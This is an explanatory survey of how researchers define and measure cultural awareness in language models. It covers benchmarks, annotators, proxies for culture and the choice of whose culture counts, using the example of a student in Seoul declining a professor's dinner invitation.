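# Cultural awareness in language models: definitions, datasets and measurement

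## What a cultural test of a language model involves

Cultural awareness in a language model is the ability to recognise the social context of a task, to know how customs, values and meanings vary between cultures, and to respond accordingly. This definition follows *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 300 papers, though other researchers define the term differently. People use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for schoolwork, health questions and professional writing, where an answer that suits one place can be odd or rude in another. To test a model's cultural awareness, researchers give it questions or writing tasks and compare its output with what people from the culture in question know, believe or find appropriate.

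Suppose a professor in Seoul invites a student to dinner. The student cannot go and asks a model to draft a message declining the invitation. The model has to write a few sentences that the student could send without embarrassment. Judging whether it has done so involves several questions, which need different tests.

### How a model produces an answer

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for". In a toy version with a vocabulary of four words, the network gives a score of 1.2 to "all", 0.9 to "the", 0.1 to "your" and −0.5 to "that". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the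 total. "All" comes out at 0.44 and "that" at 0.08. The system picks one word, adds it to the text, runs the longer text through the network again, and carries on until it produces an end marker. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words because English fills so much of the training text, while a German title of 12 words breaks into 27 tokens.)

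The model draws on patterns in its training text and does not look up rules of Korean etiquette. If that text included many messages from Korean students to their professors, the likely continuations will tend to resemble them, but if it was mostly American office email, the draft may follow American office conventions even though it is in Korean. The probabilities also depend on everything in the request, including its language and the word "Seoul", so a small change of wording can change the draft.

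There remains the matter of how to pick the word. Always taking the most probable one gives dull, repetitive text, so most systems sample, which amounts to rolling a weighted die. A setting called temperature changes the weights. The system divides each score by the temperature before applying softmax, so that the probability of word *i* with score *u* is exp(*uᵢ*/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*uⱼ*/τ) over all words, where τ is the temperature. Jurafsky and Martin work out the effect on the four-word example:

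| Word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester who asks once sees only one of its possible answers. A student who asks twice may get a warm refusal and then a curt one. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for measuring AI, advises evaluators to run each question several times and record the settings. It warns that setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not remove it, because providers process requests in batches and the batching can alter the output.

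Most chatbots also have a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's messages and that the user normally never sees. The one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens and covers, among other things, how to explain difficult ideas and how to treat people's well-being. Someone who tests a chatbot through its public app is therefore testing the model and its instructions together, and cannot easily tell which of them made the message to the professor so effusive.

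Training shapes all of this, and Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across billions of words, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it is trained on examples of requests with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, to make the model more likely to produce the chosen kind. The last stage trains it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

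Preference alignment is the stage of training that most directly shapes a model's manners. If a pair consists of two polite refusals, a person or another language model has decided which is better, and that decision reflects the judge's own background. The chosen response need not be good. In one dataset sampled in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the preferred answer to a question about ketchup is false. They write that such pairs still seem to help, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

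### Why researchers expect uneven results

Training text comes disproportionately from authors in the United States and other developed countries, and Jurafsky and Martin say that this skews what models write towards those authors' topics and perspectives. Estimates of English's share of the web vary. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet, puts English at about 20% of webpages and Chinese at 19%. The two English figures aren't directly comparable because one counts sites and the other pages, and OBDILCI's *ENGLISH@WEB* also calls the W3Techs language figures biased. OBDILCI puts Korean at 0.87% of webpages, so even on its lower estimate for English, there are about 23 English pages for each Korean one.

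These figures describe the web, and nobody outside the companies that build closed models knows exactly what data those models learn from. But open models learn mainly from snapshots of the web that the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes. In December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to help correct its surplus of English. Cleaning the data can make the skew worse, because filters meant to remove toxic text often flag harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English.

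Psychologists call the populations that supply most of their research subjects WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The label also fits much of the text used to train language models, and it can fit the tests used to evaluate them. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MoralBench, a set of moral questions for models based on a theory of morality that psychologists built from WEIRD samples. If a test has the same cultural bias as the model, it may not reveal that bias.

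None of this shows how a given model will perform. Survey comparisons have often found that models lean Western, but the amount of training text in a language only partly explains performance. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that training coverage is among the strongest predictors of performance but does not guarantee it. A model can be fluent in a language and still mishandle the norms of the people who speak it, so faultless Korean grammar in the student's message is weak evidence that the message is appropriate.

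### Benchmarks, answer keys and annotators

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. An item is a question or problem, and the answer key is the set of answers the benchmark counts as correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the key.

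Cultural benchmarks use the same methods, which suit them less well. Twenty-nine experts working with Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Exact matching appeared in 81.3% of them, human ratings in 13.0%, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) in 17.1%. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching works when a question has one right answer, but a question such as how to decline a dinner invitation has several. NAAIMES warns that evaluators who want to automate grading may end up testing what a machine can score easily rather than what they set out to measure. In cultural tests, this favours quiz questions about food and festivals.

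Another difficulty is that the answer key for a cultural benchmark comes from annotators, the people researchers pay or recruit to write, answer or check items, whereas in arithmetic it follows from the problem. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss the choice of annotators for a related task, spotting text that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists are good at recognising linguistic patterns, members of the groups have experience that others lack, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. All annotators need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot round to expose disagreements. For the dinner invitation, the annotators might be Korean professors, Korean students or scholars of Korean politeness, and there is no reason to expect them all to produce the same key.

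### What "culture" has meant

Scholars of culture have never agreed on what it is, and some of their disagreements reappear in tests of language models. AlKhamissi and colleagues trace the anthropological side of the debate. In 1911, Franz Boas rejected both ranking cultures and describing them as lists of traits; he wanted to understand each culture through its own history. Erving Goffman, in 1959, described social life as a performance in which people take on roles and work out meanings as they interact. In 1973, Clifford Geertz described culture as "webs of significance" that people weave, and he saw the scholar's job as interpreting what an act means to the people involved.

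Pawar and colleagues, following the anthropologist Leslie White, explain that psychologists study how human behaviour changes with culture, while anthropologists look beyond behaviour to the context that gives an act its meaning. For example, the meaning of casting a vote depends on whether it happens in a democracy or an autocracy. They also draw on Edward Hall's distinction between low-context communication, where people state their meaning explicitly, and high-context communication, where much of the meaning depends on shared history and relationships. Their example of high-context communication is the Japanese *haragei*, or "belly talk", which relies on unspoken understanding.

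Hall's idea suggests that what a refusal leaves out may matter as much as the reason it gives. But it is a generalisation about whole societies, and a tester who uses it to decide how one student in Seoul should write is relying on a stereotype instead of evidence.

A quiz or questionnaire can measure much of culture if culture is shared facts and beliefs, but if it is something people do together, a tester has to watch the model do something. AlKhamissi and colleagues closely examined 20 benchmarks and found that most of the prominent ones treat culture as facts or as attitudes that a survey can capture.

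### Four tests of one message

They sort benchmarks by whether these frame culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics or bias. Each framing gives a different test of the student's request.

To test knowledge, a tester could write a multiple-choice item that describes the invitation, offers four replies, and asks which one most people at a Korean university would find proper. Korean annotators supply the answer key, and software counts how often the model's choices match it. This test is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but a model that picks the right reply from a list may still write a clumsy one itself.

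Testing a model's preferences requires something like a questionnaire. The tester asks the model how strongly it agrees that students should put a professor's wishes ahead of their own plans, and compares its rating with those of Korean respondents. Researchers use the term "cultural alignment" for how closely the ratings match. A close match would not show that the message is fit to send. The student also may not need a model that shares the professor's view of deference, only one that knows about it.

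In the third test, the model writes the message and Korean readers grade it against a rubric, a scale with explicit criteria for each level. This test comes closest to what the student wants, but it costs the most, and the readers may well disagree with one another. An LLM judge is cheaper, but it relies on a model's grasp of Korean manners, which is what the test is meant to measure. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to check such judges against human ratings on a representative sample. A test that grades only the finished draft from a single exchange also gives no credit for asking a clarifying question. Jurafsky and Martin report that current models tend to guess where a person would ask for clarification. Here, a sensible helper might ask whether the professor is the student's own supervisor.

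To test for caricature, the tester sends the same request many times, changing only the student's name or city, and checks whether the drafts for Seoul are full of grovelling and talk of hierarchy that real students' messages do not contain. The comparison with real messages is necessary because the drafts for Seoul and Toronto can differ without either being wrong. The writing test may even reward a difference, since a model that adapts too little fails it. A model fails the caricature test by adapting too much.

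A single "cultural score" would hide that conflict. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers measure the parts of a composite ability separately, which seems right here.

### The tester's decisions

Wallach and colleagues propose a sequence of steps adapted from political science. A tester starts with everything people might mean by a concept, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds the instruments (guidelines, scoring rules and ways of combining scores), and then takes measurements. For the dinner message, the concept is "a suitable refusal". After talking to students and lecturers in Seoul, the tester might define it by features an annotator can look for in each draft, such as the form of address, the reason given and an offer to meet another time. Choosing those features takes no programming, and Wallach and colleagues want to keep that step separate from the technical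 ones so that non-engineers can debate it. In practice, testers move back and forth between the steps, since they have to change a definition that proves impractical to measure.

General guidance on benchmarks follows a similar course. The US standards agency, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides its draft into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A cultural test adds the questions of whose culture it is and whether the model should adapt to it. The tester has to:

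1. fix a definition of what the test measures;
2. decide whose culture counts, and who can speak for it;
3. choose or collect the items;
4. write the prompts, and set the language, system prompt and temperature;
5. decide who or what scores the answers, and by what rule;
6. check that the score holds up when repeated and measures what it should;
7. decide whether the model ought to adapt at all.

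## Choosing a definition of cultural awareness

Before writing any items, a tester has to decide what it means for a model to decline the professor's invitation well. Pawar and colleagues break cultural awareness into parts that help with this decision. The model has to recognise the social context of the task, here a student writing to a professor. It has to interpret the elements of the task in that context, such as how binding the invitation is, what reason to give and how to address the professor. It also needs knowledge of how these elements vary between cultures, because a reason that satisfies a professor in Toronto might seem inadequate to one in Seoul, or the other way round.

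Some tasks need no cultural treatment, so a model has to recognise whether culture matters before it adjusts anything. Pawar and colleagues contrast hate-speech detection, where the meaning of "hateful" depends on local norms, with mathematical reasoning, where culture makes no difference. They add that researchers have mostly built data for particular contexts and have done less to build or test models that detect the context unaided. A prompt that opens with "In Korea" can't test this ability because it already states the context.

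### Awareness and alignment

Pawar and colleagues also say that their definition encompasses cultural alignment. They take the idea from *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024), which calls a model aligned with a group when it expresses the group's views on some aspect of life. They don't argue separately for including alignment, but the reasoning seems to be that a model that understands how views vary between cultures ought to be able to produce the view that fits the context.

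Knowing a view is different from sharing it. A historian can explain why medieval courts used trial by ordeal without approving of it. Conversely, a model's unprompted answers may match those of American survey respondents even if the model cannot report that people elsewhere answer differently. Such a model is closely aligned with one group but culturally unaware.

The 2024 study shows how easily the two get mixed up. The researchers simulated the World Values Survey, which repeatedly asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values, for Egypt and the United States. They chose 30 questions and 303 respondents from each country, matched on sex, age, class, education and marital status. They told four models to answer as each of these people, in English and in Arabic, and compared the results with the real respondents' answers. The similarity score is called alignment, but AlKhamissi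 and colleagues treat it as a proxy for how much a model knows about a culture. That seems right, because a model told to answer as a working-class man from Aswan is predicting someone else's opinion.

Psychologists already have a way to measure what people know about a group's beliefs separately from what they believe themselves. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) draws on research that scores people on how accurately they estimate the share of a group that holds a belief. Someone who guesses 70% when a survey finds 68% scores well, whatever their own opinion. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language technology. It reviews more than 375 papers and identifies nine cultural capabilities that researchers try to measure or improve, ranging from translation to education. It lists predicting how members of a culture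 answer a values survey, behaving in line with a culture's values, and knowing facts about a culture as three different capabilities.

Experiments suggest that models can be stronger in some of these capabilities than in others. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares multiple-choice and free answers from open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The models chose the behaviour documented for a country far more often than they produced it in free answers. Naming the country raised the share of free answers that matched the documented behaviour by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points and multiple-choice accuracy by 5.7 to 11.4 points, but it did not always override the models' defaults. The Gemma model's free answers matched the documented behaviour 60.8% of the time when the prompt stated the value at stake but not the country, and 69.4% of the time when it gave only the country. The Llama model did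 about equally well either way. A model may know that respect matters in a situation without knowing how people there show it.

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of English-Japanese translation, cites Kharchenko and co-authors' finding that models recognise that values differ between countries but rarely adjust their answers accordingly.

Alignment with a group also requires the group to have a shared view. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that treats culture as a distribution of shared meanings, to compare 10 models with people in 10 countries on 12 topics. Even where the models matched the human consensus, as they did on corruption, they tended to overstate how far people agree, which a test that checks only the most common answer would miss.

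Including alignment in the definition makes sense if alignment means being able to state a group's views when the task calls for them, but not if it means holding those views by default. Testers who use the definition should say which meaning their scores reflect.

### Definition by choice of data

In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models from 2020 to 2024 and found that none tried to define culture explicitly. Some offered a broad phrase about a group's way of life, which would not help anyone write a test item. Researchers in these studies in effect defined culture by choosing a dataset, so those who used questions about food treated culture as food.

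Adilazuarda and colleagues call these measurable stand-ins proxies and divide them into two kinds. Demographic proxies, such as region, language, religion, ethnicity, age or class, identify the people, while semantic proxies, such as food and drink, kinship or social etiquette, identify the subject matter. Every study needs both, and a tester can combine them freely to cover topics such as festivals in Indonesia or table manners among middle-class Indians. The dinner invitation might combine South Korea with what the reviewers call social and political relations.

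The reviewers consider proxies sensible, since nobody can measure culture directly, but they want researchers to say which ones they are using. The 90 papers in their sample used a narrow range. Region served as a proxy in 37 papers and language in 35, and 17 used both. Treating countries as cultures is also problematic. The reviewers checked subject matter against a list of 21 domains in which culture strongly affects the use of words, and found only four: emotions and values, food and drink, social and political relations, and basic actions and technology. Some papers also used personal names. The reviewers point out that researchers' demographic proxies follow Western debates about diversity, so few look at caste.

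Bagheri Nezhad concludes that a benchmark can look cross-cultural and still test only one narrow part of culture, such as trivia. In a survey covering papers up to 2025, Chakraborty and colleagues report that dataset designers still rely more on coarse proxies than on established theories from social science. They included papers whose authors considered them work on culture, which is understandable but shows how little agreement there is on a definition.

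### What culture contains

A tester can choose proxies less arbitrarily with a list of what culture includes. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, offer one with four elements. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language.)

Linguistic form and style is how people express things. Polish speakers can politely offer help with an imperative, whereas English speakers would find that rude and use a question. Common ground is the knowledge that people in a culture can assume they share, including how they categorize the world. A translator who reads the Danish word *kop* can't tell whether to write "cup" or "mug" without seeing the object. Aboutness is what people care to discuss. Researchers often test opinion-detecting software on beer reviews, which mean little to people who live where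 nobody drinks beer. Objectives and values are what people strive for. This includes researchers, who tend to assume, for example, that a good summary is short.

These elements overlap. Levels of formality in Japanese are part of linguistic form, but they also reflect Japan's social hierarchy. If a tester scores the elements separately, an overfamiliar closing line in the student's message could lose points for both form and values.

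Hershcovich and colleagues also describe a conflict that no list can settle. Developers want to respect each culture's values and to reduce prejudice, but some of those values are prejudiced. Imposing outside values is a kind of colonisation, while leaving local ones alone can harm vulnerable people within the culture. The researchers admit they have no simple answer and advise developers to work with members of the culture, who can best judge which attitudes are open to challenge. Even the dinner invitation raises a mild version of this problem, because marking deference to professors as correct endorses a hierarchy that some students may dislike.

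Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, thought earlier lists gave too little weight to social interaction. They define culture as the ideas, language and social practices that arise from people's interactions in a society and change through them. From this they derive three branches with eleven elements:

| Branch | Elements, with examples |
|---|---|
| Ideational | concepts (Diwali), knowledge (local farming), values (standards of beauty), norms and morals (obedience to parents), artefacts (poetry) |
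| Linguistic | dialects (African American English); styles, registers and genres (slang, folk tales) |
| Social | relationship (colleagues), context (a wedding), communicative goals (an apology), demographics (income) |

The social branch fits the dinner invitation best, since the message depends on who is writing to whom, in what setting and for what purpose. Liu and colleagues consider both this branch and the linguistic one understudied. In their overview of datasets, more than 20 papers deal with bias, five with relationships and three with communicative goals. The scheme also usefully separates values from norms. A student and a professor may both value respect, while a norm determines whether the student should apologise once or three times. The results from *The Culture Within* suggest that a test of values is a poor substitute for a test of norms, and vice versa.

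AlKhamissi and colleagues, in their 2025 review, classify tests by the idea of culture behind them rather than by their contents. Their four framings underlie the four tests of the student's message. The knowledge framing treats culture as a stock of facts, as in BLEnD, which covers everyday life in 16 regions. The preference framing treats culture as a set of shared attitudes, which researchers get from surveys or pooled ratings. NormAd, in which models judge whether behaviour in everyday situations from 75 countries is acceptable, uses this framing. In the dynamics framing, the meaning of an act depends on the speaker, the audience and the occasion. The bias framing, which the reviewers added specifically for language technology, includes BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose stereotypes.

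The boundaries between these framings are loose. The reviewers place BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics. They also list Moral Stories under dynamics, yet criticise it for assuming that people agree and for stripping away context, faults they say undermine a test of dynamics. A benchmark's framing is therefore only a rough guide, and a tester still has to read the items to see whether a model must respond to a situation or just label it.

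### Competence, coverage and localisation

Another approach is to start with what people want from a model. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, find four aims in the literature. Researchers want models to be adaptive, giving different answers in different cultural settings. They also want models to be discerning, avoiding stereotypes and not adapting where it would be unwelcome. For example, speakers of a dialect may want software to understand it but not to write in it. The other two aims are for models to be inclusive, working well for many cultures, and nuanced, covering each one in some depth.

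Zhou and colleagues group being adaptive and discerning under competence, and being inclusive and nuanced under coverage. Each pair involves a trade-off. A model that adapts readily will sometimes adapt when it shouldn't, and a research team with a fixed budget can study many cultures or study a few well. Competence and coverage are also largely unrelated, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. For example, a quiz on 100 countries measures coverage, while grading the student's message measures competence in a single case.

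Many researchers acknowledge that their work falls short in representing culture. Zhou and colleagues checked the stated limitations of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. In 40%, the researchers said that they covered only a small subset of cultures, and in 12% that their data could not keep up with cultural change. In about 37%, they said that their proxy for culture was too narrow or too coarse.

Zhou and colleagues trace these problems to a gap in theory. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which holds that people create and contest identities as they interact, so the same way of speaking can mean different things on different occasions. One study they cite describes Asian American teenagers using a "foreign" accent both to accommodate immigrant parents and to mock classmates. A list of facts would not capture these differences in meaning, and they also argue that mining text for cultural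 facts mostly collects stereotypes. They conclude that general cultural competence is a long way off.

For most practical work, they suggest a more modest goal, localisation, which is the software industry's word for adapting a product to a market. To localise a product, developers have to say what it is for, which limits what the model has to know. They also have to name the audience, which can change which groups matter. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may be more useful to consider than nationality. Finally, developers have to decide what part the system plays in a conversation. A recipe app can helpfully suggest local substitutes for an ingredient, but a health app that guesses at a patient's customs may stigmatise the patient.

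This argument is convincing for a product with a known set of users, but less so for a general chatbot, whose developer can't list in advance who will use it or for what. The developer of an app for students at one Korean university could localise it and test it on realistic messages. ChatGPT first has to detect that it is dealing with a Korean student, the ability that Pawar and colleagues put first.

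### Adapting to what the user reveals

Saha and colleagues illustrate this point with a thought experiment. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two pairs of friends send each other. Then a third pair is shipwrecked, with its own jokes and habits. The octopus could refuse to serve them, or bluff using patterns it learnt from the first two pairs. It could also stop to learn at fixed intervals, but that works only if newcomers arrive on schedule. The best course is to notice that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going and return to listening until it has learnt enough.

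Saha and colleagues argue that most cultural benchmarks check how well the octopus imitates pairs it has already studied. Since people can form a culture around almost any combination of traits, some users will always belong to one that no test included. Saha and colleagues therefore want to measure meta-cultural competence, which combines awareness that cultures differ with the skill to explain unfamiliar ideas and to ask about expressions that may mean more than they seem to. In the student's case, a model might ask whether the professor named a date or only said "come for dinner some time".

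Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, propose a set of levels in which this kind of skill is separate. They object that researchers use "awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably, and they define each one. Awareness is accurate knowledge. Sensitivity is respectful framing in the first reply, without ranking cultures or pretending that they are all the same. Competence is the ability to adjust as the user reveals more during the conversation, which only a test with several turns can measure. This meaning of "awareness" is much narrower than Pawar and colleagues' definition. A model could count as "culturally aware" in this sense by answering factual questions correctly, so anyone reading a reported result should check which meaning applies.

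In their main example, which resembles the dinner invitation, a user from Japan wants help apologising to an older colleague. But they based the levels on theories about expatriates, students abroad and other people who enter a culture from outside, and they acknowledge that users may want help within their own culture. The student in Seoul needs a message that sounds like her, not an explanation of Korean manners. A respectful tone towards Korea doesn't show that a model can write such a message.

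### A combined measure of cultural intelligence

In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google Research (2026) argue that each existing benchmark covers only part of cultural intelligence, so developers and policymakers cannot judge whether a model is ready for a region. They divide cultural intelligence into three capabilities.

Cultural sensing is detecting whether culture matters to a request. It matters to a question about a typical breakfast, but not to one about the boiling point of water. Cultural scoping is working out which culture is relevant, from explicit cues such as a place name or implicit ones such as a dish or a dialect word. If the cues conflict or are missing, the model should acknowledge the ambiguity. For example, if asked whether chips come hot or cold, it should mention both British and American usage. Cultural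 fluency is the quality of the answer. Its three components are accurate and wide-ranging knowledge, fair representation of the variety within a culture, and suitable content, tone and register.

To measure the capabilities, Dev and colleagues break them down into indicators. One indicator for representation of variety is whether a description of an Indian breakfast includes both northern *parathas* and southern *idli* and *dosa*. Testers can check some indicators against reference sources. Others, such as tone, need human raters or an LLM judge, and the result depends heavily on who the raters are.

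Dev and colleagues want testers to combine indicators according to their goal, so their "unified" proposal does not produce a single fixed score. The developer of a product for one country could give little weight to global variety. To make different tasks comparable, Dev and colleagues suggest counting expected errors per number of queries, or how many queries a user gets through before the first error. For example, a model that gets 4 of 200 factual questions wrong and fails 30 of 200 etiquette tasks makes 2 factual errors and 15 etiquette errors per 100 queries. If errors occur at random, a user meets the first factual error at about the 50th question on average, and the first etiquette error at about the seventh task. To compare two models, they recommend counting how often each gives the better answer to the same query.

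Flexible weights let two developers publish different verdicts from the same measurements of a model, so a combined score means little without its weights. An average can also hide how the capabilities depend on one another. For example, an elegant message doesn't help the student if the model wrongly assumes she is American. The framework doesn't prevent crude answer keys either. For a question about disagreeing with one's boss, its own sample answer recommends open debate for the Dutch and an indirect approach for the Japanese, which is the sort of national generalisation a good test should catch. The paper sets out a plan and reports no results for any model. Dev and colleagues do warn that users may read a high score as a guarantee, and that rewarding dominant norms can entrench them.

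### The invitation under each definition

The table applies each approach to the student's request for a message declining the professor's dinner invitation.

| Source | What would count as a pass |
|---|---|
| Pawar and colleagues | The model recognises a student writing to a professor, handles the reason and form of address accordingly, and would handle them differently where customs differ |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) | Told to answer as a particular Korean respondent, it gives the same opinion on deference as that person did; it need not write a message |
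| Adilazuarda and colleagues | It does well on the chosen pair of proxies, such as South Korea and social relations |
| Hershcovich and colleagues | The wording is suitable, the message assumes what both people already know, it mentions what matters to them, and it respects their aims |
| Liu and colleagues | The draft fits the relationship, the setting, the goal of declining and the expected register |
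| AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) | Four separate passes: it picks the proper reply from a list, matches Korean ratings, writes a usable message and avoids caricature |
| Zhou and colleagues | It adapts to Seoul without overdoing it; in a localised product, the message works for that product's users |
| Saha and colleagues | It notices what it doesn't know about this professor and asks |
| Nejadgholi and colleagues | It knows the customs, describes them without condescension, and revises the draft when the student adds that the professor is young and informal |
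| Dev and colleagues | It detects that culture matters, identifies a Korean university as the setting, and writes an accurate message in the right tone without assuming that all professors are alike |

One draft could pass some of these tests and fail others. A stiff but correct message, written without any questions, might satisfy a tester who follows Liu and colleagues but not one who follows Saha and colleagues. A model could also pass the 2024 alignment test without being able to write the message at all.

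### Matching the definition to the purpose

Nejadgholi and colleagues advise testers to decide which capability a task requires before designing the test, and to state what the test leaves out. A system that only answers factual questions needs at least broad and accurate knowledge, which testers can measure with a quiz as long as they report the proxies it uses. For a school tutor, Nejadgholi and colleagues would test all three of their levels, since a pupil may mention halfway through a conversation that her family relies on herbal remedies.

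Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents need alignment, in the sense of accurate prediction, and should check it against the spread of opinion as well as the average. A company with a defined product and audience will probably get most from localisation. For a general chatbot about to launch in many countries, the framework from Dev and colleagues is more suitable because it tests whether the model can identify the relevant culture without help, though the company should publish the components separately. The taxonomies of Adilazuarda and colleagues and of AlKhamissi and colleagues are most useful for judging how much of culture an existing benchmark leaves out.

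Pawar and colleagues' definition is the best of these starting points for help with writing, as in the dinner invitation, provided that alignment means only the ability to express a view when asked. The definition is too general to score a draft, but the social elements from Liu and colleagues can supply the rubric's criteria. A Korean reader can check the relationship, the setting and the goal in a four-sentence message.

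## Deciding whose culture counts

The Korean reader who checks the student's message could be a sixty-year-old professor, an undergraduate in Busan, or a graduate who has lived in Toronto for ten years. They may disagree about how much apology the message needs. Choosing among them is a sampling problem, because a few readers have to represent millions of people. It is also an ethical problem, because a tester using the resulting answer key will score the manners of anyone left out as mistakes.

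### One country with two usual answers

Suppose that 60% of a country's people live in the north, where 90% give answer A to a question about manners. The other 40% live in the south, where 15% give A and the rest give B. Nationally, 60% of people give A (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60). If a tester uses the majority answer as the key, the usual southern answer is marked wrong. 40% of the population don't give the answer in the key, and southerners make up 34 of those 40 percentage points. A model that always answers A gets full marks, even though 85% of southerners give B.

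Few testers can poll a whole country. If the tester in this example picks five annotators at random and uses their majority answer, the key will be A about 68% of the time and B the other 32%, so two careful teams could publish opposite keys. Recruiting all five in the north raises the figure for A to 99%, but the key then looks more dependable only because southerners were excluded.

Agreement between annotators can also mislead. Two people picked at random from the whole country agree 52% of the time, but two northerners agree 82% of the time and two southerners about 75%. A tester who saw only the national figure might discard the question as ambiguous, even though each region has a clear answer.

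Storing the national split of 60 to 40 as the answer key is an improvement, but a model that answered A 60% of the time would match that split while being 30 points too low for the north and 45 too high for the south. The tester has to keep the region attached to each answer, and then either name the region in the prompt or accept both answers.

### Where to draw the boundary

The example is easy because the relevant boundary is known in advance. In practice, testers choose among several, and each one hides somebody.

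Countries are a convenient way to divide people into cultures, because governments make laws and run schools by country, companies launch products by country, and the big values surveys sample by country. But AlKhamissi and colleagues cite the anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson, who argue that politics, colonisation and migration made nation states, and that there is no reason to expect one culture inside each. Pawar and colleagues give Indonesia as an example of a country with many local cultures that no national label can describe. A national label also hides people who share customs across a border.

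Language is a useful marker of culture because the prompt reveals it. It also determines which words and levels of politeness are available, which matters in a message to a professor. But many societies share English, Spanish or Arabic. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a benchmark that labels cultures by language, which puts fourteen national cultures under ten labels. American and British culture share "English", Spanish and Mexican culture share "Spanish", and Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture share "Arabic". A developer in Baghdad would learn very little from a low "Arabic" score about how a model handles Iraqi culture.

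Dividing a country into regions would solve the problem in the worked example, but regional data is hard to find, and a region still contains migrants and minorities. Researchers also use "region" for areas much larger than a country. Pawar and colleagues complain that many studies of Arabic lump everyone together as the "Arab world".

Religion often predicts what people eat, drink and celebrate better than nationality does. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, give the example of Singapore, where a test based on what most people eat would miss halal and vegetarian requirements. But grouping people by religion also hides differences in how strictly they observe it and differences between countries that share a faith.

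Ethnicity can bring in minorities and emigrants whom national labels leave out, although it reveals little about class or generation. The label can also depend on who assigns it. In *CulturalTeaming* (2024), a project in which people wrote questions designed to make models fail, participants described their own cultures and the researchers sorted the descriptions into broader categories, losing some of the detail. The researchers put "Maori" under New Zealander and "Egyptian and muslim" under Egyptian. They classified "Chinese-American" by ancestry, as Chinese, but "Greek American" by residence, as American.

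The best boundary depends on the question. A tester can choose it by asking which difference between people would change the answer. For a question about public holidays, that is probably country. For the dinner invitation, I expect age and position in the university to matter more than whether the reader comes from Seoul or Busan, so a panel made up entirely of students would be too uniform even if it were spread across the provinces.

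Even if a tester doesn't specify a subgroup, the model's answers may be closer to one than to the rest. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compares the value profiles of models told to play a member of a culture with the profiles of human subgroups within it. The models came closer to some subgroups than to others, and which ones varied between communities and sometimes between models. The measure is relative, so it can't show that the closest subgroup is typical of the culture or explain why the model is closer to it. But a tester who writes "answer as a Korean" shouldn't assume that the answer is equally close to the values of all Koreans.

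### Who the existing tests cover

Four reviews have counted how researchers define the groups in their work, and their figures look inconsistent at first.

| Review | What it counted | Country or region | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adilazuarda and colleagues | More than 90 papers | 37 papers | 35 papers |
| Zhou and colleagues | 57 papers | 36% (nationality only) | no figure |
| Wu and colleagues | 105 benchmarks | 76% | 58% |
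| Chakraborty and colleagues | More than 375 papers | 22.2% | 72.8% |

The results differ partly because Chakraborty and colleagues recorded only the main proxy in each paper, while Wu and colleagues recorded every one that applied. Chakraborty and colleagues also covered a wider range of work, including translation, where language is the natural unit. Both reviews found that boundaries other than language and geography are rare. In Chakraborty and colleagues' survey, only 5% of papers mainly used one.

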